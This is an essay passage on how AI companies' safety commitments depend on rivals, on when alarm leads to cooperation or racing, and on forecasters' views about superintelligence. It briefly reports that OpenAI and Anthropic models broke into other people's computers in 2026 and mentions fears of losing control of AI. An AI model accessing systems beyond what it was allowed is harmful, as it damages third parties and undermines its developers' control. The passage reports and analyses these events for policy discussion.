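Some companies' safety rules take their competitors' actions into account. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it handles dangerous capabilities. The new version allows it to adjust its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the situation had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

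Anthropic went further when it limited its promise to pause to cases where it has a significant lead. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were so close in early 2026 that probably none of them had such a lead. If all three followed this rule, none would pause, and each could truthfully blame the other two.

These rules make sense because a careful company that stops alone may leave AI development to careless ones, and Anthropic's old promise would have constrained nobody else. OpenAI's conditions also make it harder to use a rival as an excuse. But if a rule lets a company relax its standards when others do, one company's lapse can spread to the rest, and a company already in a hurry will find it easier to believe that a rival has lowered its standards.

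### When alarm leads to agreement

Alarm has also brought rivals together. The Cuban missile crisis led to the hotline and the test ban, worry about the ozone layer led to limits on CFCs, and Anthropic's Mythos model got American and Chinese officials talking within weeks. None of this would have happened as quickly if everyone had thought there was plenty of time.

In these cases, both sides were mostly afraid of the same thing. Kennedy and Khrushchev feared a war that neither wanted, a thinner ozone layer would harm people everywhere, and criminals with a powerful hacking tool can attack any government. In the races for the bomb and for missiles, each side was afraid of what the other would do if it won. Alarm tends to push rivals towards agreement when they think the danger comes from the technology, and towards racing when they see each other as the danger.

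Katzke and Futerman's example shows why general alarm isn't enough to make a government hold back. In the example, the American government builds superintelligence because it fears a Chinese project, which it considers 20% likely, more than an accident in its own, which it considers 10% likely. If a frightening report doubles both figures, the government still builds. It holds back only if it comes to fear its own project more than China's, for example because the chance of an accident rises to 25%, or because inspections cut the chance of a secret Chinese project to 5%.

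The pauses in 2026 fit this pattern. OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their work after their own models broke into other people's computers, when the danger was plainly inside their own companies. Weeks after those incidents, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. Two years earlier, he had wanted a coalition of democracies to use AI to gain military superiority.

The case for acting alone mixes the two kinds of fear. It starts with fear of the technology, because any careless developer could cause the catastrophe. But its supporters usually assume that the careful developers are on their side and the careless ones are elsewhere, which turns the danger into a reason to attack a rival. If careful developers are also likely to fail, the same evidence should frighten Beijing as much as Washington, and the two governments have more to negotiate about.

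The rule has exceptions. The danger of fallout from the American test at Bikini came from the technology, yet the superpowers argued for nine more years before they banned tests in the atmosphere. SALT I grew largely out of each side's fear of the other's missiles. The source of the danger seems to explain which way alarm pushes governments better than how fast they move, but even that is uncertain with so few cases.

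Forecasters who expect very fast progress are similarly divided about what to do. Leopold Aschenbrenner and Daniel Kokotajlo both worked at OpenAI, and both came to think that AI could transform the world within a few years. Aschenbrenner thinks that whoever has superintelligence will dominate those who don't, and that the United States and its allies must therefore build it first. Kokotajlo is more afraid of losing control of it, and wants the United States and China to slow down together.
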